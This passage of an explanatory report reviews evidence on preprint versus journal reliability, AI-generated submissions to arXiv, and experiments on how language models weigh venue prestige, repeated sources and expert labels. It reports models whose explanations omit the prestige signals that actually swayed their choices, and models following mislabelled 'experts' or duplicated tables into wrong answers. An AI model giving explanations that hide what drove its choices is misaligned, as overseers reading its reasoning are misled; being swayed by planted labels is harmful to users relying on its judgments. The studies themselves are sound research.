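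Earlier work on COVID-19 gave similar results. The Journalist's Resource's *How different are preprints from their published versions?* describes a 2022 study by Liam Brierley and colleagues, who compared 184 preprints with their journal versions by hand. The conclusions in the abstract changed substantially in 17.2% of the COVID-19 papers and 7.2% of the others. According to Times Higher Education's *Preprints ‘largely unchanged’ by peer review, even during Covid*, most of these changes did not qualitatively alter the paper's conclusions, and only one journal version contradicted its preprint's main conclusion.

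A paper can change more between preprint and journal than its abstract shows. The Medical Republic's *Most covid preprints were published, but use caution* reports an analysis of more than 150 preprints from 2021 on treating or preventing COVID-19. The main conclusion changed in only two. But more than half of the papers had different outcomes, analyses or results in the journal version, and nearly 30% of the primary outcomes (the measures researchers choose as the main test of a treatment) changed. It's a little worrying that the conclusions stayed the same through so many changes to the evidence for them.

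None of these studies isolates the effect of peer review. As the second PREreview critic notes, authors also improve their papers on their own and in response to readers of the preprint. A claim that stays the same between preprint and journal article can also still be false. If reviewers rarely catch bad data, both versions will contain the same mistake.

The study of 72,644 preprints also found that papers with preprints were less likely to be retracted than papers without them. The first reviewer couldn't tell how the researchers had chosen the papers without preprints, so this comparison deserves little weight for now. Authors who post preprints may be more careful, or work in fields where journals retract fewer papers.

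*Downstream Retraction of Preprinted Research in the Life and Medical Sciences* (2022) identified 30 retracted journal articles that had started as preprints on three large servers, and warned that a preprint may not show that its journal version was retracted. An assistant that finds a preprint should check whether it has a journal version and whether that version has been retracted.

### The preprints that journals never publish

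Every paired comparison leaves out the preprints that have no journal version. Drawing conclusions about all preprints from the ones that reached a journal is survivorship bias. The study of 72,644 preprints suggested that bioRxiv preprints may be a reliable early source of biomedical knowledge. As the second reviewer objected, that doesn't follow, because those without a journal version could be much worse.

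Journals seem to eventually publish most preprints in biology and medicine. The Journalist's Resource gives estimates of about two-thirds to three-quarters for biomedical preprints. It also describes a study by David Nicholson and colleagues in which more than 77% of bioRxiv preprints had a published version. The figure for the 2021 COVID-19 preprints was close to 80%.

To see how much the missing preprints could matter, suppose that 80% of the preprints that journals later publish have a correct main claim. The table shows the share of *all* preprints that would be correct under different assumptions about the rest. The first row uses bioRxiv's publication rate of 77%, and the second assumes a server where journals publish only 40% of the preprints.

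| | Rest are 75% correct | Rest are 40% correct |
|---|---|---|
| Journals publish 77% | 79% | 71% |
| Journals publish 40% | 77% | 56% |

A paired study would produce the same result in all four cases because it examines only the group in which 80% of papers are correct. If 80% of journal articles in general are also correct, the odds that an article is correct are between 1.1 and 3 times the odds for a preprint.

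In the pill-reminder case, the assistant's probability that the app works was 24% after it considered the size and results of both trials. Multiplying the odds by 3, the most pessimistic figure for preprints, would raise this to about 49%. That probably gives the journal trial too much weight. Some unpublished preprints fail because they are small or badly designed, and the assistant has already taken into account that this one is large.

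The age of a preprint also matters. In the bottom right case, a preprint posted last week has a 56% chance of being correct, because nobody knows yet whether a journal will take it. If it is still unpublished after several years, its chance is 40%. The lower figure applies only if its authors wanted a journal to publish it, since some move to other jobs or don't bother to submit.

A better study would take a random sample of preprints, whether or not they were later published in journals, and test their claims. *PreprintToPaper dataset* (Badalova, Sienkiewicz and Mayr, 2025) provides metadata for 145,517 bioRxiv preprints. Datasets like this would make the sampling fairly easy, but testing the claims would be expensive.

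Marcoci, Wilkinson and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting the replicability of social and behavioural science claims in COVID-19 preprints*, came closest to comparing the reliability of preprints with that of journal articles. They selected 100 claims from preprints about the pandemic, and replication teams in the SCORE programme tested some of them on new data or on existing data that the original researchers hadn't used. Of the 29 replications with enough statistical power, 19 (66%) succeeded. In one that failed, a correlation that had been 0.81 among the original 64 participants was about zero among 700.

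The preprints did better than SCORE's journal papers, whose rate was 49%, but with 29 replications their true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 47% to 80%. The comparison is also uneven, because the preprints were all about one new subject and replication teams chose claims that suited their expertise and availability. The result counts against the idea that preprints are far less reliable than journal articles, at least in social science, but it isn't evidence that they are more reliable in general.

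Marcoci and colleagues also asked people to predict which claims would replicate. The more experienced group expected 65% of them to replicate, which was almost exactly right, but it classified only 61% of the claims correctly. Predicting that every claim would replicate would have scored 66%. Beginners classified 69% correctly. Both groups estimated the overall reliability of these preprints well but could barely tell which ones to believe.

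Evidence from medicine is thinner. The Journalist's Resource mentions a comparison of 13 COVID-19 trials on medRxiv, a server for health research, with 16 unrelated published trials. Positive spin on the results was more common in the preprints' titles and abstracts. That is a reason to read past the abstract, but it doesn't show that the results were wrong.

### How much a rejection means

Some preprints lack a journal or conference version because reviewers rejected them. The best evidence on how to interpret a rejection comes from NeurIPS, the machine learning conference. In 2014 its organisers, Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, had two committees independently judge the same 166 submissions. The committees disagreed on 43 of them, or 26%. The 2021 organisers repeated the experiment with 882 submissions, and the committees disagreed on 23% of them.

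Those figures make the process look more consistent than it was, because both committees rejected most papers and would often have agreed by chance. In 2014, one committee rejected more than half of the papers that the other accepted, which is the source of the estimate that about 60% of decisions were arbitrary. In 2021, the figure was about half.

In a simple model, each committee's score combines a paper's merit with random error, both following bell curves, and the top 22.5% of papers get in. The two committees' scores must have a correlation of about 0.44 to produce the disagreement seen in 2014. A paper that just misses the cutoff would then have about a 32% chance of acceptance by a second committee, and so would a paper that just gets in. For these two papers, the difference between "accepted at NeurIPS" and "preprint" carries practically no information.

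Acceptance decisions are still informative for papers further from the cutoff. In the same model, a randomly chosen rejected paper has only about a 17% chance of being accepted by a second committee, and the average accepted paper is about 1.1 standard deviations better than the average rejected one. But "better" here means by the standards the committees share, which include novelty and importance as well as correctness.

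Cortes and Lawrence later followed up the 2014 papers and found that reviewers' scores had no correlation with later citations among accepted papers, but some among rejected ones. They concluded that the reviewers were good at spotting poor papers but bad at spotting good ones. Citations are a doubtful measure of quality, but the conclusion fits the disagreement between the committees. Some conferences post their reviews, so an assistant can sometimes see how close a decision was. If three reviewers found the same flaw in a proof, that is much better evidence against it than rejection alone.

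### What counts as a preprint depends on the field

In machine learning, researchers often post a paper on arXiv around the time they submit it to a conference, and others keep citing that version after the conference accepts it. Readers therefore can't tell from an arXiv citation alone whether a conference accepted or rejected the paper. An assistant that marks down every arXiv paper in this field will mark down many that it would have trusted if the citation had named the conference.

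Mathematicians also rely heavily on preprints. Grigori Perelman posted the proof of the Poincaré conjecture on arXiv in 2002 and 2003 and never submitted it to a journal, but specialists worked through it and accepted it. A proof's text contains what a reader needs to find its errors. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI posted 722 mathematics preprints on October 6, 2026 and withdrew three the next day. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two depended on.

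Preprints in biology are usually manuscripts on their way to a journal. Fernández Gayol (2026) explains in *More than feedback* that bioRxiv and medRxiv let researchers post reviews of a preprint once it is online, though such reviews are still uncommon. These reviews can be more useful to an AI assistant than a journal's acceptance because the assistant can read the objections and check whether they are right, as with the two PREreview critiques above.

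Medical preprints report results that could affect patients before anyone outside the team has assessed them, so medRxiv has extra requirements. According to Sever and Teal (2026), in *Trust Signals and Accountability*, authors must supply a clinical trial's ID and name the ethics body that approved the work. If the pill-reminder preprint is on medRxiv, the assistant can use the ID to look up the trial's registration and see whether the researchers changed their primary outcome. Given how often outcomes changed in the COVID-19 preprints, this check would be worth doing for the journal trial too.

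### AI-written manuscripts

Most of this evidence concerns preprints from before AI could write a convincing paper cheaply. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) reports that arXiv received 20,569 submissions in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. Growth was fastest in AI research. Gault (2026) reports a sixfold rise across computer science, but Avasthi (2026) attributes it to arXiv's AI category alone. Avasthi's version is more plausible, because if computer science had made up even a third of submissions in September 2024, a sixfold rise would have taken it past arXiv's total for September 2026.

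Many of the new papers are poor. ArXiv says it is seeing more thin papers, more studies split into several articles, and more dense AI-written text. Thomas Dietterich, chair of its editorial advisory council, told Gault that a fairly small share of authors submit a large number of the low-quality papers.

The servers have responded with a series of restrictions:

- Since January 2026, new arXiv authors have needed an endorsement from an existing author. An academic email address used to be enough.
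- In May 2026, arXiv said it would ban authors for a year if they submitted AI slop.
- Since October 1, 2026, each arXiv author can submit only two papers a month.
- SocArXiv turned away most papers about AI for about three months from November 2025 to relieve its moderators, and then released an AI policy, as its director Cohen (2026) describes.

Submissions still reached a record 42,152 in October, the first month of the cap, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). Avasthi objects that the cap ties the pace of science to how much time volunteer moderators have, and notes that rejected papers count towards an author's limit. A critic in Inside Higher Ed's *Ban on Authors Who Submit AI Content “Welcome but Unenforceable”* (2026) doubts that arXiv can enforce its bans at this scale, and points out that arXiv's mission is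 to share papers quickly rather than check their quality.

An influx of papers produced with AI tools could make the average preprint much less reliable. Suppose 20,000 preprints used to appear each month, and 70% were correct. If AI tools add another 20,000, of which 30% are correct, the overall rate falls to 50%, even though the original kind of paper is as reliable as before. An assistant that learned how reliable preprints were from the older papers would now trust the average preprint too much.

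Nobody seems to have measured how much the real rate has changed. The arXiv figures include submissions that moderators reject, and AI tools also help people write good papers and find mistakes in them. Journals presumably receive many of the same poor manuscripts, so their reliability may have fallen too. The reliability gap between preprints and articles has probably widened, but only if journal reviewers catch more of the poor manuscripts than server moderators do.

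AI also weakens some of the checks an assistant could make for itself, because a fluent, tidy manuscript is now easy to produce. Sever and Teal, who help run the organisation behind bioRxiv and medRxiv, think that tracing data back to its source is more realistic than detecting fakes afterwards, since AI can now invent whole images. They also want preprint servers to verify who authors are, so that someone is accountable for each paper. But they accept that no such signal can establish whether researchers did what they say they did, and a journal's acceptance can't establish this either.

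## How language models use prestige when they recommend, cite and grade papers

A venue's name deserves little weight in most of the fields studied, but language models may still give it a lot. Researchers have tested how prestige affects the way models recommend papers, compile reference lists, and grade manuscripts or their authors.

### Swapping the labels on papers

In the most direct test of recommendations, Jinadu and colleagues wrote 250 research questions on 25 computer science topics and matched each question with ten real papers. They gave a model each paper's title, abstract, venue, year, citation count, and its authors' affiliations and h-indices. (A researcher with an h-index of 20 has 20 papers with at least 20 citations each.) They then asked the model to recommend the one paper that best addressed the question.

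Each model answered every question under three conditions, with the same titles and abstracts in each. In the original condition, all the information was authentic. In the swapped condition, authority information was exchanged between prestigious and obscure papers. For example, one paper came from NAACL, a leading conference on language processing, and had 767 citations and an author with an h-index of 167. These details were exchanged with those of a paper from a little-known venue, which had 60 citations and a highest author h-index of 7. In the inflated condition, a middling paper was given elite authors and affiliations, an elite venue, and three to five times its real citation count.

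The eight models gave 17,898 usable responses. Swapping changed 39.2% of recommendations, and inflation changed 21.7%. These figures average over three sets of instructions, two of which told the model to ignore prestige. With the third, neutral set, swapping changed 44.2% of recommendations.

| Model | Changed after swapping | Changed after inflation | Explanations that mention authority |
|---|---|---|---|
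| GPT-5.4 | 22.4% | 12.4% | 8.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 24.8% | 11.6% | 17.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 26.9% | 15.5% | 12.3% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 33.2% | 14.0% | 11.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | 41.9% | 35.4% | 15.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 49.7% | 22.0% | 23.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 51.6% | 28.8% | 18.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.2% | 35.2% | 34.6% |

The three commercial frontier models at the top of the table changed their recommendations least. GPT-4o-mini, a smaller commercial model tested separately, had a flip rate of 37.6% under swapping, which is typical of the small open models. Flip rates also varied by topic, from 15.7% for questions about attention mechanisms to 57.8% for text summarisation.

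To find out which signals matter most, the researchers ran a pilot of 15,000 trials that attached different authority information to the same title and abstract. Venue carried the most weight (35% of the total), followed by the authors' median h-index (29%), their highest h-index (19%), the citation count (14%) and affiliation (3%). The pilot used three of the small open models, so this ranking may not apply to frontier models. Together, the five signals explained only a small part of the models' choices.

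### How much of the change is due to prestige

Some of the 39.2% flip rate may be due to chance, because models usually answer with some randomness. Jinadu and colleagues used default settings, asked each question once per condition, and did not report how often a model changes its answer when the information stays the same. The 21.7% flip rate in the inflated condition is a rough upper limit for random changes, because they would occur there too. Subtracting it from 39.2% leaves about 17.5 percentage points that the swap itself probably caused. For the three frontier models, the same subtraction leaves 10 to 13 points.

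Each group's share of the recommendations is a better guide, because random changes mostly cancel out. With authentic information, top-tier papers made up 30% of the candidates but received 52.1% of the recommendations. After the swap, the same papers received 32.5%. If the effects of content and authority information add up, and the swap exactly reverses the effect of authority information, then about 12 points of the models' 22-point preference for top-tier papers came from the titles and abstracts, and about 10 came from the labels. This crude estimate suggests that the models responded to both.

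When credentials were swapped, only 40.9% of the changed recommendations went to papers with higher authority, whereas most should have if the models had simply favoured prestige. Top-tier papers lost 19.6 points of their share, but the low-tier papers that received their credentials gained only 8.4, and mid-tier papers gained almost as much. Losing prestige seems to have hurt a paper more than gaining it helped. A model might also have recognised a well-known paper and treated its new venue as implausible, though the study didn't test this.

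The models chose papers with inflated credentials barely more often than expected (27.1% against 25.6%), although 68.2% of the recommendations that changed moved towards higher authority. The 27.1% figure is puzzling, because the study describes the inflated papers as mid-tier, and all mid-tier papers together received only 22.8% of recommendations in this condition. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose inflated papers slightly less often than expected, while Qwen 2.5 chose them 43% more often. Some of these papers were also already prestigious. In the study's example, the inflated paper had already appeared at EMNLP, another leading conference, so its venue stayed the same.

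The models saw only abstracts and might have relied less on the labels if they had read the full papers. The experiment also covered only computer science, and the frontier models answered without extended reasoning, so it can't show how a model that reasons at length would judge a medical trial.

### Telling a model to ignore prestige

To keep the model from considering prestige, Jinadu and colleagues tried a mild instruction to judge only technical merit and relevance, and a stronger one to judge only the content of the abstract.

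The mild instruction hardly changed the overall flip rate, which went from 44.2% to 41.9%. Among the three frontier models, it raised the rate by 3.9 points. That increase is statistically significant for the three as a group but not for any one of them, so it could be a fluke. A possible explanation is that models were told to disregard fame, institutions, h-indices and citation counts, but not venue. A model that followed the instruction literally would have had only venue left as a prestige signal, and venue was the strongest of these signals in the pilot.

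The strong instruction did name venues, and it lowered the flip rate under swapped prestige in all eight models, from 44.2% to 31.4% overall. Under inflated prestige, the rate barely fell, from 21.8% to 21.0%. The researchers conclude that instructions help models resist swapped prestige but not inflated prestige. But the rate would also barely fall if most flips under inflation were random, since an instruction about prestige can't prevent random flips.

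The models' explanations mentioned some mark of authority 31.6% of the time with neutral instructions and 7.6% of the time with the strong instruction. Mentions therefore fell by about three quarters, while the flip rate fell by less than a third. Some flips are random, which exaggerates this contrast. If the rate under inflation approximates the rate of random flips, the rate of other flips fell by a little over half, still less than mentions did.

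People who check a model by reading its explanations can miss the influence of prestige. GPT-5.4 mentioned authority least of the eight models, but more than a fifth of its recommendations still changed under swapping. References to venues made up less than 3% of all the mentions, even though venue had the most influence in the pilot. An assistant that recommends the famous journal's pill-reminder trial could explain the choice by praising the trial's methods.

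Instructions have had similarly limited success against gender bias. *Who Gets Cited?* (He, 2026) gave models candidate references that differed only in whether the authors' names were male or female. GPT-4o favoured male names when one gender outnumbered the other, and prompts designed to counter such biases reduced them only modestly.

### Famous papers in reference lists

When a model writes a reference list from memory, the real papers it names are mostly highly cited. In *How Deep Do Large Language Models Internalize Scientific Literature and Citation Practices?*, Algaba, Holst and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o the abstracts and publication details of 10,000 papers and asked it to suggest references for each. About 43% of its roughly 275,000 suggestions matched real publications. Of these, about 90% were among the 10% most cited in their field and year, and over 60% were in the top 1%,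 more than twice the rate in the papers' own reference lists.

GPT-4o also leaned towards prestigious journals. *Cell*, *JAMA* and *Circulation* were among the ten journals it cited most, but not among the ten that the papers' authors cited most. The authors' top ten included *PLOS ONE* and *Applied Physics Letters*.

In *Large Language Models Reflect Human Citation Patterns with a Heightened Citation Bias* (2025), Algaba, Mazijn and colleagues removed the citations from the introductions of 166 machine learning papers and asked GPT-4 to fill them in. The real papers it suggested had a median citation count 1,326 higher than that of the original references. But the mix of venues was similar, and the difference in citation counts persisted after the researchers controlled for venue. This suggests that a preference for famous venues isn't the main cause of the bias toward highly cited papers.

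Memorization probably explains part of the difference. A heavily cited paper appears many times in the training text, so a model is more likely to get its title and authors right. Researchers can also look up citation counts only for references that exist, so the comparison leaves out invented ones. In the experiment on machine learning papers, GPT-4 was more likely to invent a reference where the original paper had cited a less well-known work.

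More recent models behave in much the same way. Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, checked 69,557 references from ten models in four fields. The median citation count of each model's confirmed references ranged from 359 to about 1,130, while the typical paper in these fields has between 50 and 100. The prompts explain some of this gap, because they asked for work that was either "recent and influential" or "seminal and foundational", and such work has more citations. The prompts did not ask for open-access work, but between 77% and 92% of the models' confirmed references were free to read, compared with 50% to 55% of the literature. This fits the idea that models cite work that appeared often in their training data.

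A model that recalls references more accurately doesn't necessarily choose less famous ones. GPT-5-mini made up or garbled 11.4% of its references, compared with 45.3% for the older GPT-4o-mini, but its confirmed references were even more heavily cited.

Models may be fairer than people in that they favour close colleagues less when they cite. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Citing Less Critically*, had six models rewrite the citation sentences in 1,746 papers on language processing. People often cite authors close to them in their network of collaborators, especially to support a point, but the models tended to cite more distant ones. The models also cited popular and older papers more than the human authors had, and criticised the cited work less. The difference in popularity was larger for citations that drew a contrast, where human authors more often cited recent, niche work. An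 author with few connections might therefore do better with a model, provided that the paper is already popular.

### The same favourites with the status hidden

The studies of reference lists can't show how much prestige itself affects models' choices, because none of them changed a paper's status while keeping its content the same. A famous paper may also be more relevant or more clearly written. In *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?*, Alemohammad, Zhang and colleagues (2026) hid the status information and checked whether models still concentrated on a few papers.

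The researchers collected 120 papers on knowledge distillation, a technique for training a small AI model to imitate a larger one. Each paper had 50 to 500 citations. For each task, a model saw 30 randomly chosen papers and wrote a short review or position piece that could cite at most ten. The titles and abstracts were real, but the researchers invented the authors' names, reassigned the years at random, and left out the venues and citation counts.

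All eleven models, from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, still strongly favoured some papers. The most-cited tenth of the papers received between 23% and 30% of each model's citations, compared with 15.6% if the model had chosen at random from the same lists. Each model left between 2 and 20 papers uncited, even though each paper came up about 30 times.

The models largely shared these preferences, with an average correlation of about 0.7 between any two models. Models from different companies agreed nearly as much as models from the same company. Because of this agreement, even the best mixture of models kept about 55% of the average model's excess concentration. Jinadu and colleagues found similar agreement between their three frontier models, which chose the same paper out of ten more than 60% of the time.

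The papers' content explained about 90% of the variation in how often GPT-5 mini chose each one. When the researchers moved the titles and abstracts to different records, the model's preferences moved with them. Paraphrasing the abstracts made almost no difference. The models tended to favour papers on core methods over applied ones. For example, "Distilling Knowledge by Mimicking Features" did well, and a paper on detecting objects in 3D did badly. The invented surnames also had a small effect, which is hard to justify on any theory of source trust.

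Eight human experts worked from some of the same lists, and their pooled choices looked almost random, with no detectable shared favourites. Alemohammad and colleagues take this as evidence that the models' favourites aren't simply the most relevant papers. That conclusion seems too strong. One person did 41 of the experts' 53 tasks, and an expert whose choices look random may have broad tastes or may have found it hard to tell the papers apart. The experiment also covered only one topic in machine learning.

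The result is still a reason not to attribute every citation of a famous paper to prestige. If a model keeps citing the same few papers without being given their venues, removing venue names won't make it cite more widely.

Prestige could still have shaped the preferences earlier, during training. Scientists cite papers partly because of their status, and a model trained on their writing may have learned what much-cited papers tend to be about. Alemohammad and colleagues leave open whether the models learned these citation habits or independently developed similar criteria for what is worth citing. If they learned the habits, some credentialism would remain even with all journal names hidden from them.

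### Grading manuscripts and their authors

Some studies asked models for a score instead of a choice. Leyva-Vázquez and Smarandache (2026), in *Institutional Prestige as Geographic Bias in Large Language Models*, had four small or older models rate job candidates, loan applicants and others from 0 to 10. The candidates' credentials differed only in where they had studied (MIT or the University of Guayaquil in Ecuador) and where they had published. The table shows the average scores.

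| | Published in *Nature* | Published in a little-known journal |
|---|---|---|
| MIT | 7.97 | 6.23 |
| University of Guayaquil | 7.82 | 5.69 |

The journal changed the average score by 1.94 points and the institution by 0.34, a ratio of 5.7 to 1. This agrees with the pilot by Jinadu and colleagues, in which venue mattered much more than affiliation. The exact ratio means little, however, because the contrast between the journals was extreme. One was *Nature* and the other was *Neutrosophic Computing and Machine Learning*, which Leyva-Vázquez edits. Comparing *Nature* with an ordinary specialist journal would probably have produced a much smaller difference. The models were also rating people, and a *Nature* paper is reasonable evidence that someone is a capable researcher, though it is little evidence of whether they will repay a loan.

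The institution mattered less for candidates who had published in *Nature* (0.15 points) than for the others (0.53). This is roughly consistent with a strong credential making a weaker one less informative. It could also be a ceiling effect, because candidates with a *Nature* paper already scored close to 8.

Llama 3.1 8B had the smallest journal effect of the four models, at 0.88 points, but the highest flip rate in the recommendation experiment. The tasks differ, but this is another reason to suspect that much of its flip rate came from instability rather than sensitivity to prestige.

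*Prestige over merit* (Howell, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether authors' affiliations affect peer review by GPT-4o-mini. The model acted as editor and reviewer for ten papers from the journal *PNAS*, each attributed to invented authors at Harvard, Stanford or one of two less prestigious public universities nearby. The less prestigious affiliations lowered the editor's quality score by about 1% and the reviewer's by 0.6%. They also raised the reviewer's rate of recommending rejection from 6.7% to 7.2%, a difference that was only just statistically significant.

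These effects are small, but the test probably understates what could happen in practice. All ten papers had already passed review at a leading journal, so few were near rejection. *Justice in Judgment* (Macharla Vasu, Sheth and colleagues, 2025) found that authors' seniority and publication records could change the decision for papers near the acceptance threshold. It also found a strong bias in favour of highly ranked institutions. The biases were clearer in the probabilities a model assigned to the possible scores than in the score it gave. For example, a model may give two papers a 7 but assign a higher probability to an 8 for the one from the famous university.

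*Affiliation Bias in Peer Review of Abstracts by a Large Language Model* (von Wedel, Schmitt and colleagues, 2024), an early test of ChatGPT on medical abstracts, is less informative. Von Wedel summarises it as showing that institutional bias can persist or modestly increase when language models support peer review.

Howell and colleagues call the effect of affiliation a bias because the manuscripts were identical. Affiliations were assigned at random, so they carried no information about the manuscripts in the experiment. Outside the experiment, an affiliation could be evidence about data that a reviewer can't inspect, but GPT-4o-mini probably wasn't estimating this carefully. When the researchers had a related OpenAI model write CVs for the same invented authors, it made those at the prestigious universities far more likely to have tenure, although tenure is actually more common at less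 research-intensive institutions.

Howell and colleagues recommend removing names and affiliations before a model sees a paper, which should be more reliable than telling the model to ignore them. But removing them may not be enough, because GPT-4o-mini could identify who had actually written six of the ten papers from the text alone, until the researchers reworded the titles and abstracts.

### How human reviewers compare

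Human reviewers also favour prestige. In 2017, Andrew Tomkins and colleagues reported an experiment at a prestigious computer science conference, where 500 papers each went to two reviewers who could see the authors' names and two who couldn't. According to *Weak evidence of country- and institution-related status bias in the peer review of abstracts*, the reviewers who could see the names were more likely to accept papers from top-ranked universities than from lower-ranked ones. Howell and colleagues cite a similar trial at a leading economics journal, where hiding the authors' identities lowered the acceptance rate for authors from top-ranked institutions.

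The evidence on people is more mixed when they judge only abstracts. In one experiment with 899 public health professors, changing the authors' affiliation from a poor country to a rich one made the professors more likely to recommend one of four abstracts to a colleague, but the results for the other three were inconclusive. The professors' ratings of the strength of the evidence showed no bias.

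Nobody seems to have given people and models the same manuscripts with the same changes of affiliation, so it isn't clear which are more biased. A model's bias can also influence the people who use it. *Authority Bias in Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) reports experiments in which 977 people decided which abstracts belonged in a literature review. Journal prestige had little effect on their decisions, except that a prestigious label led them to include more irrelevant abstracts. An AI system's recommendation had a strong and consistent effect. Someone who pays little attention to journal names might therefore still favour papers from famous journals if their AI assistant favours those journals in its recommendations.

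## How language models use sources when they decide what is true

Other experiments test what models believe more directly than paper recommendations do. They ask models which of two conflicting statements is correct, or whether a single statement is true, while varying who supposedly said it. The kind of source makes a large difference in these experiments, but journal prestige made almost no difference in the one large test of it.

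### Conflicts between invented sources

Training exposes models to opinions about real newspapers and possibly to the facts those newspapers reported. To keep this from affecting the results, Schuster and colleagues used only fictional material. They assembled 7,440 pairs of conflicting facts, such as two different headquarters for the same invented company, and presented each pair as two tables. They had the model choose between the two values and recorded the probability it gave each one, first without sources and then with them. The change in probability measured the effect of the sources. For example, one table might come from a fictional civil registry and the other from a social media account called @GrantedMortal7505.

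The 13 open models came from four families and produced largely similar results. Overall, they gave the most weight to governments, then newspapers, then private individuals and social media accounts. Eleven of the 13 ranked both governments and newspapers above both individuals and social media accounts. All 13 also tended to give more weight to newspapers with a larger circulation and accounts with more followers, but academic titles made little difference.

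Much of this ranking is sensible. A civil registry should be a more reliable source for someone's date of birth than a stranger. The preference for large circulations is harder to defend, because a newspaper can be popular without being accurate.

Without sources, the tables give no reason to prefer either value, so the right response is to say that the question can't be answered. When Schuster and colleagues offered that option, seven of the 13 models gave it a probability below 3%. Most models abstained about as often when the sources were named.

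Asking a model which sources it finds credible is a poor substitute for this kind of test. In 139 of 195 comparisons, the preference models stated when asked directly was the same as the one in their answers, but stronger. In 38, it was the opposite.

### Repetition can outweigh the source

A copied report adds no evidence. Schuster and colleagues tested whether models allow for this by pitting a government agency, usually the most trusted source, against social media accounts, usually among the least trusted. They strengthened the social media side in three ways:

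| What the model saw on the social media side | Average shift in preference |
|---|---|
| The same table twice, from the same account | 30.0 points |
| The same table twice, from two different accounts | 33.9 points |
| One table, attributed to two accounts | 6.2 points |

When the social media table appeared twice, all the models preferred it to the government's version, even if both copies came from a single account. They still preferred the government's version when the social media table appeared once with two accounts named as its source.

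This is nearly the opposite of what probability theory implies. A second account is new evidence if it is at all independent of the first. Even with a likelihood ratio of only 2, it should raise a 50% belief to 67%. But for these models, a second account added only about 4 to 6 points, while a duplicate of the first account's table added 30. An assistant that retrieves ten rewrites of one press release could make the same mistake.

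Telling the models to assess the sources and ignore simple repetition helped, but usually not enough to restore their original ranking. Training worked better. Schuster and colleagues trained a copy of Gemma 3 4B, a small model, to give the same answers when a prompt repeated a table as the original model gave without the repetition. They also told the trained model to consider credibility.

The training used newspapers and private individuals as sources, and the test used governments and social media accounts. When a government source conflicted with a table that had no source, repetition shifted the original model's preference by 45.9 points and the trained model's by 9.6. Without repetition, the model's preference for the government source fell from 29.6 points to 21.5 after training.

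The method preserves whatever ranking a model already has, including any unwarranted preference for popular newspapers. It might also teach a model to disregard real corroboration, because after training the model treated two accounts in separate tables more like two accounts named on one table. The repeated tables were also identical, so a program could have deleted the duplicates, but reworded copies are much harder to recognise.

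### Following experts into error

In *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, Bajaj and Tiganj (2026) gave four models 900 yes-or-no questions, along with answers supposedly given by other people or models. Some prompts said that one, three, five or nine friends had all given the same answer, while others attributed that answer to domain experts or other language models. The answer was correct half the time, regardless of the stated source.

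The expert label had by far the largest effect. On reading comprehension questions with a passage supplied, the models gave the wrong answer 36.5% of the time when nine experts endorsed it, compared with 16.0% when nine other language models did. Without any advice, they got roughly 11% of these questions wrong. On moral questions, they followed nine mistaken experts 63.9% of the time. Friends had about as much influence as other language models.

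A model that follows a wrong expert may still be judging sources sensibly. Each prompt stood alone, so the models couldn't learn that these experts were right only half the time, and real experts are right much more often. A better test is whether the models gave the experts more weight than real experts deserve.

The researchers could measure that weight in one model, Llama 3.3 70B, because they had access to its answer probabilities. On the reading questions, nine mistaken experts shifted its log-odds towards the wrong answer by 7.97, nine language models by 3.70, and nine friends by 2.31. Assuming natural logarithms, these shifts correspond to likelihood ratios of about 2,900, 40 and 10. Nine independent experts who were each right 71% of the time would justify a ratio of about 2,900, so the expert accuracy implied by Llama's shift was not excessive.

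The passage usually settled the question. If nine experts disagree with a reader's interpretation of a paragraph, that is a good reason to reread it, but once the text is clear, their opinion should matter very little. Yet in about a quarter of the cases where the label was wrong, the models' answers followed the label instead of the passage.

In a second experiment, one human and one language model gave opposite answers. The tested models rarely changed their original answers. When the human was an expert, they did so on about 7% of the reading questions, and 91% of those changes were towards the expert's answer. When the human was a friend, about 60% of the changes were towards the other language model's answer.

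### When the label outweighs the article

The differences among journals and newspapers are less obvious than the difference between an expert and a friend. Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026), in *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, tested twelve models, most of them small, for preferences among real outlets and venues. They asked the models directly which of two sources was better. They also tested this indirectly by showing the models two articles with the same meaning, each attributed to a different source, and asking which article was better.

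The models' preferences depended on the subject. When the researchers asked for seminar readings, models chose the paper labelled *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time if it was about health, but only 19% if it was about computer vision. This is broadly how good source trust should work. But some preferences were odd. For papers on computational linguistics, *Symmetry*, a physics and mathematics journal, ranked above WMT, a conference on machine translation.

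The 96% figure shows that the preference was consistent, but not that it was strong. If two papers are otherwise identical, a reader who thinks one journal is 1% more reliable than the other should pick that journal's paper every time. To find out how much weight a model gives to the source, researchers need to test it on pairs where the source favors one paper and the content favors the other.

Khan and colleagues took 3,855 news events from AllSides, a site that collects left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning coverage of the same event, and asked models to choose one of three articles. Showing the sources substantially changed the larger models' choices. Swapping the labels changed them again, and the outlet's name often influenced the choice more than the article's content did. These models chose a right-leaning article much more often when it carried the name of a left-leaning or centrist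 outlet.

Telling the models not to favour any source had little effect, and sometimes increased their preference for left-leaning and centrist outlets. Instructions that told a model what to look for worked much better. In a shopping task, GPT-4.1 Nano chose the cheapest seller 48.4% of the time by default and 70% of the time when told to prioritise price. Asking an assistant to compare sample sizes may therefore work better than asking it to disregard the journal.

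A source's name can also lose its effect when it appears in an unfamiliar form. GPT-4.1 Nano preferred Associated Press Fact Check in 80% of comparisons that used its full name, but in only 53% of those that used its X handle. Khan and colleagues warn that a forger could exploit the same weakness by choosing a name that resembles a trusted outlet's.

In these tasks, the models had to choose the better article or the better reading, not judge what was true. Someone can reasonably prefer a newspaper's style or thoroughness without believing its rival is wrong.

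### Citations attached to true and false claims

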